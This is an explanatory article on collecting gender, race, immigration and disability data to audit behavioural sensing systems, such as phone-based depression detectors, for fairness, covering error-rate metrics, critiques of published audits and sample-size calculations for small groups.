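# Collecting gender, race, immigration and disability data to audit sensing systems for fairness

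## What is a fairness audit of a sensing system, and why does it need identity data?

Behavioural sensing infers people's behaviour or health from data that phones, wearables or room sensors collect over time. Researchers use it to estimate depression, stress, sleep, physical activity and heart rhythm. A fairness audit tests whether such a system's errors or outcomes differ between groups of people, for example whether a depression model misses more cases among immigrant students than among their classmates. For each person in the evaluation dataset, which is the data used to test the model, the auditor needs to know whether the model was right and which group the person belongs to. The group information is identity data, and it includes gender, race, immigration status and disability. An item of identity data is a sensitive attribute if its use or disclosure can expose someone to unfair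 treatment, and collecting it for an audit can create that risk.

### From phone logs to a prediction

Much of this research takes place on university campuses. *GLOBEM Dataset* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), for example, describes data collection at an American research university each spring from 2018 to 2021. Undergraduates installed an app on their phones and wore a Fitbit for a ten-week term. The app logged location, screen unlocks, calls and nearby Bluetooth devices, and the Fitbit logged steps and sleep. In all, 497 students took part, some in more than one year.

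Raw logs are too bulky and irregular for most models, so software reduces each day to a row of numbers called features, such as hours asleep, distance travelled, time spent at home and screen unlocks at night. The model also needs examples with known answers, which come from questionnaires. Students filled in a four-item scale of depression and anxiety symptoms (the PHQ-4) every week and a longer depression inventory (the BDI-II) at the end of term. The researchers gave each response a yes-or-no label for at least mild symptoms, based on whether its score was above a cut-off. About 40% of the end-of-term responses and 47% of the weekly ones were above it. The researchers then paired each label with the preceding 28 days of features and trained the model on these pairs. Given 28 days of features from someone whose answers were not used in training, the model predicts yes or no.

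A sensing system that flags depressed students is often wrong. Xu and colleagues scored 18 algorithms on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of depressed students correctly flagged and the share of other students correctly cleared. Guessing scores 0.50. The best algorithm reached 0.69 when tested on later weeks of data from the same students it was trained on, and none scored above 0.55 when trained on three years of data and tested on the fourth.

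Newer systems replace the trained classifier with a language model. *TimeSRL* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tunes one to describe a person's behaviour in words and predict from that description alone, because models that do well on one cohort often do worse on another. *OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses no training. Its language-model agents use the same campus data to classify a student's depression symptoms as improved, stable or worse. They were right 56% of the time, compared with 45% for always answering "stable". That is real progress, but the agents were still wrong 44% of the time, so it matters which students get the wrong answers.

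### Counting the errors by group

An audit mainly uses three rates. Accuracy is the share of all people the model classifies correctly. The false negative rate is the share of people with the condition that the model misses, and the false positive rate is the share of people without it that the model flags. An auditor computes each rate separately for each group, then subtracts one group's rate from another's.

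*Illuminating the Unseen* (Zhang, Das Swain and colleagues, 2024) uses an invented example of 20 people. Six belong to a protected group, meaning the group the auditor worries about, and 14 do not. The table gives the paper's counts and two rows calculated from them.

| | Protected group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified, of all members | 4 of 6 (67%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Missed, of those who are depressed | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
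| Wrongly flagged, of those who are not depressed | 1 of 2 (50%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| Flagged by this model | 2 of 6 (33%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Flagged by a perfect model | 4 of 6 (67%) | 5 of 14 (36%) |

Over all 20 people, the model is right 13 times, an accuracy of 65%. Its accuracy is 33% for the protected group and 79% for everyone else. That gap is already large, but accuracy combines two kinds of mistake with different consequences. A student the model misses hears nothing from the counselling service, while a student it wrongly flags gets attention she did not need and may not have wanted, and perhaps a record of it. Splitting the same data by true label separates the two kinds of mistake, and in this example the protected group's problem is mainly missed cases.

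Which gap deserves more weight depends on how the prediction is used. *KAISEN* (2026) sets out an audit procedure for clinical risk models that derives the metric to report from the decision the model informs. For a campus system meant to offer help, there is some reason to prioritize missed cases. *Mental health among first-generation college students* (Lipson, Diaz and colleagues, 2023) compared students whose parents had not completed college with other students, using survey answers from 192,202 people on 277 American campuses. Symptoms were common in both groups, but first-generation students used mental health services less than other students with the same level of symptoms. A depressed first-generation student whom the model misses is therefore also less likely to seek care without being prompted.

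Splitting the 20 people this way leaves one comparison of four people with five and another of two with nine. In the second, a single changed prediction would move the protected group's false positive rate by 50 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues therefore run a significance test on each comparison, though no test can make up for a group that is too small.

### Why equal rates of flagging are a poor target

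Demographic parity, or statistical parity, is a popular alternative that compares how often the model flags each group, regardless of errors, and counts equal rates as fair. Zhang and colleagues decided against it for depression because the condition is more common in some groups than in others. In the campus data, first-generation students, immigrants and students who were not men had notably higher depression scores in the 2018 and 2021 cohorts.

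The 20-person example shows how badly demographic parity can mislead. The flawed model flags 33% of the protected group and 43% of the others, a gap of about ten points. A perfect model would flag 67% and 36%, a gap of 31 points. The flawed model is therefore fairer by demographic parity, even though it misses three out of four depressed people in the protected group. Whenever true rates differ between groups, a developer can flag both groups equally only by leaving depressed people unflagged in one group or flagging healthy people in the other.

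Some researchers still use the measure. In *Fairness in Mobile Phone–Based Mental Health Assessment Algorithms*, Park, Arunachalam and colleagues (2022) report it alongside gaps in accuracy and error rates. They also report it as a ratio, dividing the unprivileged group's rate of favourable predictions by the privileged group's, and count anything under 0.8 as biased. Their favourable prediction is good mental health. For the 20 people, the flawed model has a ratio of 1.17 and passes, while the perfect model has a ratio of 0.52 and fails.

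Parity can still help reveal problems with the labels. Error rates are only as good as the labels, and these labels are self-reports, whose validity as a measure of depression Xu and colleagues acknowledge is disputed. Suppose that immigrant students understate their symptoms on the questionnaire. A model that reproduces the understatement will look accurate for them, and comparing error rates will not expose the problem. Flagging rates do not depend on the labels in this way, so an odd pattern in them can be a reason to check the questionnaire. However, parity remains a bad thing to optimise when the groups really do differ.

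### Why deleting the attribute does not help

Keeping identity data such as race and gender out of a model offers little protection against discrimination. *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools* (Adler, Stamatis and colleagues, 2024) points out that most models that predict depression from phone data already exclude it, and explains why they can still be biased. If people in one group move around more when they are depressed, and people in another group move around less, the same movement data has opposite meanings for the two groups. A model that uses only movement data will learn one of those meanings and be wrong about the other group.

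Younger people use their phones more than older people do. A model that has learned to treat heavy phone use as a warning sign of depression may therefore rank a healthy 20-year-old as higher risk than a depressed 60-year-old, even without any data on age. The model also treats two people with identical phone logs identically, which comes close to what researchers call individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar treatment. But people with similar logs are not necessarily similar in other ways. Group fairness, which compares results across groups defined in advance, can detect the failure, but computing it requires data on which group each person belongs to.

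Removing the training step may not remove the problem either. The agents that Ji and colleagues built receive sensor features, an earlier questionnaire score, and general research findings, such as a link between more time at home and higher anxiety. A student who lives with family, or whose disability makes travel tiring, may spend a lot of time at home for reasons unrelated to anxiety. To find out whether such students get worse predictions, an audit has to identify them and compare their prediction errors with those of other students.

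Deleting identity data also doesn't remove all the information about identity. Yfantidou, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) note in *(Un)fair devices*, a review of research on personal devices, that even heart-rate and step data can predict demographic characteristics. If the gender column is dropped from a dataset, a model can still pick up on any traces of gender in the other columns.

Deleting identity data prevents auditors from checking whether a system works equally well for different groups. Park and colleagues built a model that sorted 55 people into better and worse mental health from their call logs, and the best version was right 78.57% of the time. That overall figure doesn't show whether the model was less accurate for some groups. The study that supplied the data had recorded gender, so they could score the 34 men and 21 women separately, and they found that accuracy differed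 by 15.85 percentage points. If the original researchers had not recorded gender, the gap would have been just as large, but nobody could have measured it.

### Sensor data hide what photographs show

If a set of face photographs has no demographic records, an auditor can still ask people to sort the photographs by apparent skin tone, though they will do so crudely and with some mistakes. People can't do the same with readings from a pulse oximeter, the clip or watch sensor that estimates blood oxygen, although skin tone can affect those readings. Yfantidou and colleagues draw this contrast and add that a sensor records an effect without its cause. A jump in heart rate might come from stress or from alcohol, for example, and an auditor can't tell which from the heart rate data alone.

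Models can predict demographics from heart rate and steps by finding statistical traces that no human reader would notice, but these predictions are guesses. An audit that relies on them (a practice known as proxy inference) takes on their errors, which may well affect the same unusual people whom the original model gets wrong. There is also little reason to expect step counts to reveal whether someone's parents finished college.

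Researchers therefore have to ask participants for identity data, usually during the study, while the participants are still in contact. The campus project asked students during the study about first-generation status, immigrant background and disability, along with gender and race, so Zhang and colleagues could audit algorithms on its data years after the first students had enrolled.

### Testing with an attribute and predicting with it

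An auditor can use people's immigration status to test a model without giving that status to the model. The status is stored in the evaluation dataset, and the auditor uses it after the model has made its predictions to compare right and wrong answers across groups. A few hundred volunteers supply the information once, and the finished product never needs to ask its users for it. If immigration status were an input to the model, every future user would have to disclose it, or the system would have to guess it, for as long as the system ran.

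People who object to sensing apps that know their race usually have in mind apps that use race to make predictions, and the objection has much less force against using race only to test an app. But when an audit finds a gap, closing it can require the system itself to use identity data. Park and colleagues cut their accuracy gap to 1.66 points by adjusting each person's call features according to how that person ranks among others of the same gender. The method worked well, but a system built on it would need to know each new caller's gender. Zhang and colleagues, more directly, fed first-generation status to one of the depression algorithms, which removed the disparity for that attribute and opened one for gender. A repair may therefore need more identity data than the audit did, followed by another audit of attributes that had looked fine before. The first audit is still worth doing, since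 a developer who finds a gap can also collect better data, restrict who uses the product or withdraw it.

### Harm tied to identity and harm tied to situation

Zhang and colleagues use the term "identity-based harm" for a system performing worse for people with a particular sensitive attribute. They argue that audits have looked at too few attributes, and that the ones worth checking depend on the setting. A situated identity is one that matters in a particular setting. For example, being a first-generation student can affect a person's money, working hours and confidence at a university, but may not matter in a running app. *KAISEN* makes a similar point about medicine, where an audit of only race and sex misses disparities associated with insurance, income, education and housing.

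Situation-based harm arises when a system fails because of the device, the surroundings or the place in which someone uses it. For example, a model developed mostly on iPhone data may work poorly on Android phones. Zhang and colleagues found another case in a model that used data from wristbands and classroom sensors to estimate how engaged 23 school pupils were in lessons. Its estimates of emotional engagement were more accurate when pupils were comfortable with the room temperature than when they wanted it cooler or warmer. Most pupils reported being comfortable at some times and uncomfortable at others, so the comparison was largely between moments and only partly between people.

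That difference affects what an auditor has to collect. An auditor can record phone models and room temperatures without asking anyone awkward questions. But both can depend on income. Android phones tend to be much cheaper, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that poorer people, with less access to air conditioning, may experience more of the temperature errors. This is conjecture, and data from one private school cannot test it. That would take a study that recorded both family income and room temperature.

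## What have audits of sensing systems found?

Few researchers who build sensing systems check whether the systems work equally well for different groups, and most of those who check find a gap. Yfantidou and colleagues searched a leading journal in the field, the *Proceedings of the ACM on Interactive, Mobile, Wearable and Ubiquitous Technologies*, for papers published from 2018 to 2025. They screened 957 papers and kept 89, about 5% of all the papers the journal published in those years.

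A paper qualified if it measured how a system's performance varied with at least one sensitive attribute, so separate error rates for men and women would have been enough. The share was also 5% in an earlier version of the review, which covered 2018 to 2022, so three more years of publications have not raised it. Zhang and colleagues note that 90% of the papers counted in that version looked only at gender and age. The reviewers' list of attributes includes religion, marital status and country of origin, but not first-generation student status or immigration status.

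The share of qualifying papers was lower at three other venues. In 2022, 15 of the journal's 154 papers qualified (10%), compared with 3 of 38 at the MobiSys conference (8%), 5 of 319 in *IEEE Transactions on Mobile Computing* (2%) and none of 56 at the MobiCom conference.

Outsiders also can't easily audit the remaining systems afterwards, because many papers include little information about who took part. Only about one in ten reported participants' race, fewer than two in ten their education, and fewer than four in ten their ages. The papers that reported race had 625 participants on average, of whom 556 (89%) were White. A few large studies can dominate these averages, so the typical small study may look different. Convenience is part of the problem. For *Towards Human-Centered Behavioral Sensing for Student Support*, the audit's first author, Zhang (2025), interviewed sensing researchers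 in five countries, and several said they recruited at universities because students were easier to reach.

### Gaps with a physical cause

Many of the performance differences reported in the 89 papers have a simple physical explanation. Systems that monitor breathing make larger errors for people with smaller bodies and weaker chest movements. Radar that recognises people by their walk does worse with children, who walk less regularly than adults. A necklace that detects eating is less reliable for people with a high body mass index, partly because the sensor sits at a different distance from the neck. Dreadlocks can block the gap that one speech-enhancement device needs to pick up sound. Optical sensors are known to be less accurate for some skin tones.

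An engineer who knows how a sensor works can anticipate many of these failures and recruit people with different bodies to test for them. Failures are harder to anticipate in a model that infers depression from movement or phone use, because they depend on what a behaviour means in someone's life.

About three in ten laboratory studies found no gap between groups, compared with about one in twenty studies in everyday settings. Yfantidou and colleagues take this as a sign that controlled conditions hide biases. That is plausible, but the figure for everyday settings represents only one or two papers, because just 29% of the 89 papers, or about 26, were field studies. Authors may also be more likely to report a comparison between groups when they have found a difference, which would make gaps look more common than they are. Three out of four papers, whether or not they found a gap, reported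 no attempt to reduce one.

### A campus dataset with unusual coverage

The most detailed audit of situated identities uses GLOBEM, the campus dataset from four spring terms. It has 155 participants from 2018, 218 from 2019, 137 from 2020 and 195 from 2021. Some students took part in more than one year, so these 705 person-years come from 497 people. Xu and colleagues oversampled women, immigrants and what they call first-generation participants. Of the 705 person-years, 58.9% are from women, 24.2% from immigrants, 38.2% from first-generation participants and 9.1% from disabled people. Asian students make up 53.9% and White students 31.9%, whereas the samples in the review were 89% White.

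Some groups are still tiny. The students who gave Black as their only race numbered five, six, three and four in the successive years.

The data also leave out some of the people who most need help. Xu and colleagues excluded anyone who completed fewer than two weekly surveys or had more than 75% of their sensor data missing. They acknowledge that severely depressed students may stop answering surveys or even charging their phones. A depression detector would presumably fail these students too, but an audit would miss those errors because the students are not in the data.

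It is unclear how many first-generation students the dataset contains. The supplement to the dataset paper defines "first generation" as having parents who immigrated to the United States, which would make the 38.2% children of immigrants. Zhang gives the same yearly counts but labels them first-generation college students. The supplement's definition fits the counts better. In every year, the counts for immigrants, first, second and third generation, and students who preferred not to answer add up to the number of participants, as answers to a single question about family migration would. In 2018, for example, 34, 53, 11 and 57 add up to 155. First-generation college students would not fit into such a list because they can belong to any of its categories.

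The audit itself may have used a separate question about parents' education. Its charts of depression scores use the label "bachelor" alongside "first-generation college students", which suggests a comparison by parents' degrees. If so, its results do concern first-generation students, but 38.2% is still not a reliable figure for their share of the dataset.

### Eight depression detectors

Zhang and colleagues started with nine published methods for detecting depression from phone and wearable data. They dropped one because their version scored about 0.11 lower in balanced accuracy than an earlier reimplementation. They tested the other eight on each year's data, using the end-of-term depression inventory as the true label.

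The audit compared students by gender, race, sexual orientation, immigration status and first-generation college status. Each comparison split them into only two groups, such as men and everyone else, or White students and everyone else. More than half the students were Asian, so the race comparison was largely between White and Asian students, and a detector could do very badly for Black students without much effect on the result.

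For each comparison, the researchers scored every correct prediction as 1 and every wrong one as 0. They then ran a Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the pooled values from two groups and measures whether one group tends to rank higher. With only ones and zeros, this amounts to comparing the share of correct predictions in each group. They tested accuracy, false negative rates and false positive rates separately for each of eight detectors, four years and five attributes, for a total of 480 tests.

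Every detector had a significant gap on at least one attribute. The more accurate detectors tended to have fewer gaps, and one of them had no significant gap in accuracy or false positive rate in any year.

With 480 tests at a 5% significance level, about 24 would show gaps by chance even if no real differences existed. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. But they applied it to five attributes at a time, separately for each detector, year and rate, which makes 12 batches per detector. If a detector had no real gaps, each batch would still have a 5% chance of producing a false one. The chance of at least one false gap across all 12 would be about 46% if the batches were independent. A gap or two in a single detector is therefore weak evidence. Chance is much less likely to explain gaps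 in all eight detectors, although they were tested on the same students and could share the same flukes.

The detectors showed fewer gaps in 2020, when data collection began just as the pandemic closed the campus. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the effects of COVID-19 may have overshadowed differences between groups. Sample size and accuracy could also explain the result. The 2020 sample was the smallest of the four, so a real gap was less likely to reach significance. Six of the eight detectors also had their best balanced accuracy that year, so there were fewer errors that could fall unevenly across groups.

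### Why the size of the gaps is unknown

The audit does not report how large the gaps were. The 480 numbers in its main table are captioned as adjusted p-values, but the formula in the appendix shows that they are not.

To apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to five tests, a researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a threshold of 0.05 times its rank, divided by five. The thresholds are therefore 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 whatever the p-values are, unless some are tied. Zhang and colleagues counted a gap as significant if its p-value was below its own threshold. For example, if the p-values were 0.004, 0.015, 0.035, 0.2 and 0.6, only the first two gaps would be significant.

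The table prints these thresholds. A value of 0.01 beside "immigration status" means only that immigration status had the smallest p-value of the five attributes in that batch. A reader can't tell from it what the p-value was, which group did worse or by how much. The researchers mark the significant results separately, so a reader can see which gaps passed the test. But a gap of five percentage points would look the same as a gap of fifty, and a university deciding whether to use one of these detectors would need to know how large the gap is.

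Zhang still listed the audit as a preprint in 2025. A journal version might have included the missing figures. Error rates for each group would be more useful than anything now in the table.

### Weak detectors can look fair

Most of the detectors barely work. The table gives their balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.500.

| What the detector relies on | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
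| Location | 0.538 | 0.516 | 0.541 | 0.502 |
| Location and screen use | 0.539 | 0.513 | 0.588 | 0.500 |
| Location and physical activity | 0.552 | 0.609 | 0.563 | 0.609 |
| Several sensors, standard classifiers | 0.538 | 0.518 | 0.514 | 0.514 |
| Averages and trends over two weeks | 0.565 | 0.500 | 0.577 | 0.516 |
| Several sensors, related tasks learned together | 0.574 | 0.558 | 0.611 | 0.553 |
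| Rules about behaviour in context | 0.688 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.733 |
| Comparison with similar students | 0.753 | 0.690 | 0.791 | 0.686 |

Six of the eight detectors never scored above 0.611, and 13 of those six detectors' 24 yearly scores were below 0.55. Detectors that score this low are too unreliable to use on any group, whatever an audit finds.

Weak detectors also make audit results hard to interpret. In 2019, the detector based on two-week averages and trends scored 0.500. For both false negatives and false positives, all five attributes have the same threshold that year, 0.03, which corresponds to the middle rank. All five would tie if the detector classified every student the same way. For example, if it classified everyone as not depressed, the false negative rate would be 100% for both immigrants and other students, and an audit comparing those rates would find no gap.

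A depression detector that labels everyone as not depressed has the same false positive and false negative rates in every group, but it is more accurate in groups with less depression. A useless detector can therefore look fair on both error rates and unfair on accuracy, and neither result reflects how well it reads anyone's behaviour.

The two detectors that clearly beat guessing are better evidence, and they tended to have fewer gaps, which is encouraging. But members of the GLOBEM team developed both, and the audit tested them on a single campus. Showing that better detectors are generally fairer would require data from other universities.

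### A repair that may not be one

Zhang and colleagues tried to repair the detector that uses rules about behaviour in context. Its only significant gap was in 2020, when its false negative rate differed between first-generation students and others. They gave the detector each student's first-generation status in training and testing, and the gap was no longer significant. But two new gender gaps appeared in 2021, in accuracy and in false positive rate. The researchers conclude that reducing harm to one group can create harm to another. They also mention a worse result for sexual orientation, although their table marks no significant gap for it.

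The printed threshold for gender in 2021 was 0.01 both before and after the change, but only the later result was significant. The p-value must have fallen, but the table does not show by how much. The gender gap could have grown a lot, or the p-value could have been just above the threshold before the change and just below it afterwards.

The appendix gives a reason to distrust small changes like these. The researchers repeated the experiment with each of the other attributes. Giving the same detector immigration status, race or sexual orientation also removed the first-generation gap and opened the gender gaps. Removing the first-generation gap evidently did not require data on who was a first-generation student. Perhaps the original gap was so close to the threshold that almost any change to the model would have removed it.

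For most of the other detectors, adding an attribute either left fairness on that attribute unchanged or made it worse. Across the 40 combinations of detector and added attribute, the number of years with a significant false negative gap for that attribute rose in 20, stayed the same in 19 and fell in only one, which is the example in the paper's main text.

Results from the detector based on location and screen use suggest why. With first-generation status added, it had fewer accuracy gaps on all five attributes. Yet gaps between first-generation students and others appeared in three more years for false negatives and in all four years for false positives. A detector that gets little information from its sensors will probably rely on any attribute correlated with depression. If it flags first-generation students more readily, it will miss fewer of those who are depressed and wrongly flag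 more of those who are not. Both error rates then diverge from those of other students, while overall accuracy can be about the same for both groups.

This experiment therefore does little to justify giving identity data to a deployed model. The repair might still work with a stronger detector, which could use the attribute to interpret sensor data rather than as a substitute for them. But anyone proposing it should report both error rates for every attribute, before and after the change.

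### A classroom study with no reported gender gap

Zhang and colleagues also audited the classroom engagement model, which was built on the En-Gage dataset. In that dataset, 23 pupils aged 15 to 17 (13 girls and 10 boys) completed 291 surveys over four weeks. The model predicted the pupils' emotional, cognitive and behavioural engagement on scales from 1 to 5. Cognitive engagement means the effort a pupil puts into understanding, and behavioural engagement means taking part in activities.

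These predictions are scores, so false negative rates do not apply. The researchers used mean squared error, the average squared difference between the model's predictions and the pupils' own answers. A lower value means more accurate predictions.

| | Emotional | Cognitive | Behavioural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 0.708 | 0.711 | 0.800 |
| Boys | 0.693 | 0.822 | 0.674 |
| Comfortable with the temperature | 0.631 | 0.774 | 0.687 |
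| Wanted it cooler | 0.822 | 0.755 | 0.730 |
| Wanted it warmer | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.915 |

The researchers report no evidence of bias by gender. However, the error for cognitive engagement was 16% higher for boys, and the error for behavioural engagement was 19% higher for girls. Their significance test was not suited to detecting such differences because it used signed errors, in which overestimates cancel out underestimates. If a model scored half the girls two points too high and the other half two points too low, but was nearly perfect for the boys, the average signed error would be about zero for both groups and the test would find no difference. With so few pupils, the gender differences may well be noise, but the study does not establish that the model works equally well for girls and boys.

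The same test did find a difference by thermal comfort, but only for emotional engagement (p = 0.011). On average, the model's predictions were too low when pupils were comfortable and too high when they wanted the room cooler or warmer. Mean squared error was also 30% higher for pupils who wanted it cooler than for comfortable ones. For cognitive engagement, though, the errors were largest for comfortable pupils.

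The researchers examined several factors, including thermal comfort, gender, class groups and the lesson a pupil had just had. They made 45 comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons. Six had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about two. The smallest, 0.003, was for a language class with two participating pupils. The thermal comfort result is worth testing in a larger study, but it does not establish a flaw in classroom sensing.

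Here too the researchers tried a fix, this time by giving the model each pupil's language class. The gap between language classes was no longer significant, but the gap for thermal comfort barely changed. No new gap appeared among the factors they checked.

### Other countries and other years

Zhang and colleagues cite two studies in which model performance also varied by country. One inferred mood in college students from eight countries, and the other recognised everyday activities in Denmark, Italy, Mongolia, Paraguay and the United Kingdom. Yfantidou and colleagues describe work by Meegahapola and colleagues in which partly personalised models for a particular country or continent did better than models that ignored where people lived.

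The researchers whom Zhang interviewed offered some explanations. One had tried to predict the productivity of Japanese office workers from their mental health, and was confused to find that people in very poor mental health still worked very efficiently. Another had worked on a model that inferred stress in Korean office workers by treating the way they typed as a sign of anger, but it failed because workers typed gently even when they were angry. These are anecdotes, but they fit Adler and colleagues' finding that, in American phone data, the behaviours that predicted depression differed between demographic and socioeconomic groups.

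The meaning of a behaviour can also change over time for the same population. In the GLOBEM data, frequent phone use in the morning was associated with more depression before the pandemic and with less depression after it began. Xu and colleagues suggest that once students depended on their phones for many daily routines, low use may have become the sign of lost interest. Daily steps fell by nearly half between the first two years and the last two. A model trained in 2019 could have passed an audit in spring 2019 and performed badly for some groups a year later, particularly if lockdown changed their routines more than other people's.

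Bias can enter before anyone trains a model. *Uncovering Bias in Personal Informatics* (Yfantidou, Sermpezis and colleagues, 2023) followed three existing self-tracking datasets from collection through model building to use. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found evidence of harm at every stage.

Audits commonly find gaps between groups, but the group that is worse off varies with the sensor, the algorithm, the country and the year. To learn whether a new depression app will fail immigrant students, someone therefore has to test it on immigrant students rather than rely on earlier studies. The test probably has to be repeated after the app or the students' lives change.

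Developers sometimes hope to avoid the problem by adapting models to each person. About one in five of the papers that Yfantidou and colleagues reviewed trained separate models for individuals or for groups with something in common. Adapting to individuals is attractive because the finished product doesn't need data on anyone's race or immigration status. But the model may adapt better to some people than to others. One researcher told Zhang that it is probably easier to draw insights from people with regular routines. A student who works night shifts to pay for college might benefit less from personalisation than a classmate with a fixed timetable.

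### The groups that remain untested

There is very little evidence about the attributes that sensing studies seldom record. The GLOBEM audit covers first-generation and immigrant students at one American university, but it gives no usable estimate of how much worse the detectors work for them. The dataset counts anyone born in another country as an immigrant, including citizens who arrived as babies, students on visas and students with no authorisation to stay, so the results are not about legal immigration status.

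Zhang and colleagues had meant to include disability in their results but dropped it because the dataset had too few disabled students: 5 from 2018, 21 from 2019, 22 from 2020 and 16 from 2021. In 2018, about 35% of all participants scored above the cut-off for depression. At that rate, about two of the five disabled students would have done so, too few to calculate a meaningful false negative rate. Pooling the four years would have given 64 records, some probably from the same students, but the researchers audited each year separately.

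## How many people must a group contain before an audit can judge it?

Suppose a depression detector misses 50% of the depressed people in one group and 30% in another. To have a good chance of detecting this difference, an audit needs between 50 and 90 depressed people in the first group. If disabled students were depressed as often as their classmates, each year of GLOBEM included only two to nine depressed disabled students.

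### From a gap to a number of participants

In this example, the false negative rate is 50% for disabled students and 30% for everyone else. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap, in either direction, when none exists. The calculation has four steps.

1. The detector either catches or misses each depressed person, so the variance in each group is the miss rate times the catch rate. That is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for disabled students and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the others.
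2. On the normal curve, the 5% two-sided risk corresponds to 1.96 and the 80% power to 0.84. The number of depressed people needed in each group is (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.21) / 0.20², or about 90.
3. Only depressed people count towards a false negative rate. If 40% of participants are depressed, 90 depressed disabled students means about 225 disabled students.
4. If 9.1% of participants are disabled, as in GLOBEM, finding 225 of them takes roughly 2,500 participants. The GLOBEM samples had 137 to 218.

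The figure of 2,500 is somewhat too high, because a study that large would also contain about 900 depressed students without disabilities, ten times the number required in step 2. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that allows for groups of unequal size. With the same inputs, it yields about 1,460 participants, still nearly seven times the largest GLOBEM sample. The table gives results from this formula for some other designs.

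| Design | All participants | Disabled | Depressed and disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90 depressed people in both groups, no oversampling | 2,500 | 225 | 90 |
| Unequal groups, no oversampling | 1,460 | 133 | 53 |
| The same, but for a gap of 40% against 30% | 5,600 | 510 | 205 |
| Smallest possible total, with oversampling | 450 | 235 | 94 |

Adding people without disabilities lowers the number of depressed disabled students the audit needs, but never below about 49, because the uncertainty about that group's own rate remains.

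Singh and colleagues also let the auditor set a tolerance, the largest gap that is acceptable. To show that the gap exceeds five percentage points rather than zero, the number needed would rise from 1,460 to about 2,600. All these figures depend on guesses about the error rates, which the auditor has to base on earlier audits or a small pilot study.

### What five depressed people can reveal

A group with five depressed members is typical of the numbers above. For such a group, the table gives the false negative rate's exact 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result.

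| Missed, out of five | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 52% |
| 1 | 20% | 1% to 72% |
| 2 | 40% | 5% to 85% |
| 3 | 60% | 15% to 95% |
| 4 | 80% | 28% to 99% |
| 5 | 100% | 48% to 100% |

A detector that catches all five students could still miss half of the wider group they belong to. The range excludes the other students' 30% miss rate only in the last row, where the detector misses all five. If the group's true miss rate is 50%, that result has a one in 32 chance of occurring, so this audit would detect a serious problem about 3% of the time.

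### "No significant gap" is not evidence of fairness

An auditor who tests a small group should expect a non-significant result whether or not the detector is fair. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) audited a model of hospital readmission and found no detectable variation in false negative rates. They concluded that their samples were too small to establish whether the model worked equally well for everyone.

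It helps to report any such result with the minimum detectable gap, the smallest true gap that the audit had an 80% chance of finding. *KAISEN* calculates it from the number of people with the condition in the smallest group. In its synthetic patient data, the gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was significant for none of 16 diseases, but the minimum detectable gap was 33 points. For a group with five depressed members, the same formula gives about 81 points. The formula is only a rough guide at that size, but failing to find a significant gap in so small a group is not good evidence that the system is fair.

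The verdict also depends on who bears the burden of proof. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) contrasts an optimist, who presumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise, with a pessimist, who presumes the reverse. For very small groups, either presumption is almost impossible to overturn. For example, someone who presumes that the detector misses half of depressed disabled students could still hold that view after it had caught all five, given the interval above.

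Showing that a detector is fair takes more people than detecting a large gap between groups. If the detector misses 30% of depressed people in both groups, an audit would need about 360 depressed people in each group to show, with 80% power, that the miss rates differ by less than ten percentage points.

The company Anterior uses a workable rule in its audit of software that reviews requests for insurers to approve treatment. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) counts a comparison as inconclusive if its power to detect a meaningful gap is below 80%. An audit with 80% power still misses such a gap one time in five, so Anterior also uses a better test, which is whether the confidence interval for the gap stays within the company's tolerance.

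### More weeks of data do not add people

Sensing studies produce a lot of data per person, which can make a group look larger than it is. In GLOBEM, Xu and colleagues collected an average of 11.6 depression labels per participant, so five depressed students could supply about 58 predictions to score. But if the detector is wrong about a student in April because she works nights, it will probably be wrong about her in May too.

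A standard correction divides the number of predictions by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of predictions per person and ρ is the correlation between errors for the same person. If ρ is 0.5, the 58 predictions are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and collecting more from the same people could never raise that above ten. The classroom engagement audit's 291 surveys came from only 23 pupils.

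Some published audits count records instead of people, or at least make the difference easy to overlook. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) requires at least 30 positive cases before it compares a group's error rates. One racial group in its diabetes data qualified with 31 hospital readmissions, but these came from only 24 patients. An auditor should judge a group's size by the number of people in it, and use an uncertainty interval that allows for repeated records from the same person.

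### Testing many attributes and their intersections

Each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm, as with the GLOBEM audit's 480 tests. Testing five independent attributes at the 5% level gives a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. Five yes-or-no attributes also combine into 32 intersectional groups, such as disabled immigrant women who are heterosexual and first-generation students. Testing all 32 groups would raise the chance to about 81%.

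The simplest protection against false alarms from running several tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% false-alarm rate among them. It makes each real gap harder to detect, so the audit needs about 49% more people for five tests and roughly twice as many for 32. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less demanding. The number of people needed also depends on which test the audit uses. In simulations with 100 to 1,000 people, *FairTree* (2026) compared two tests for differences in a model's errors. One detected almost none of the moderate differences, while the other detected a meaningful share.

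Groups shrink when an audit combines attributes. If disability and immigrant background were independent, about 2% of GLOBEM participants would be disabled immigrants, or four people in the 2021 sample, perhaps two of them depressed. Detecting the 20-point gap for disabled immigrants would take about 5,700 participants, before any correction for multiple tests. Herlihy and colleagues' evaluation dataset of 5,000 patients included six Hispanic women over 80.

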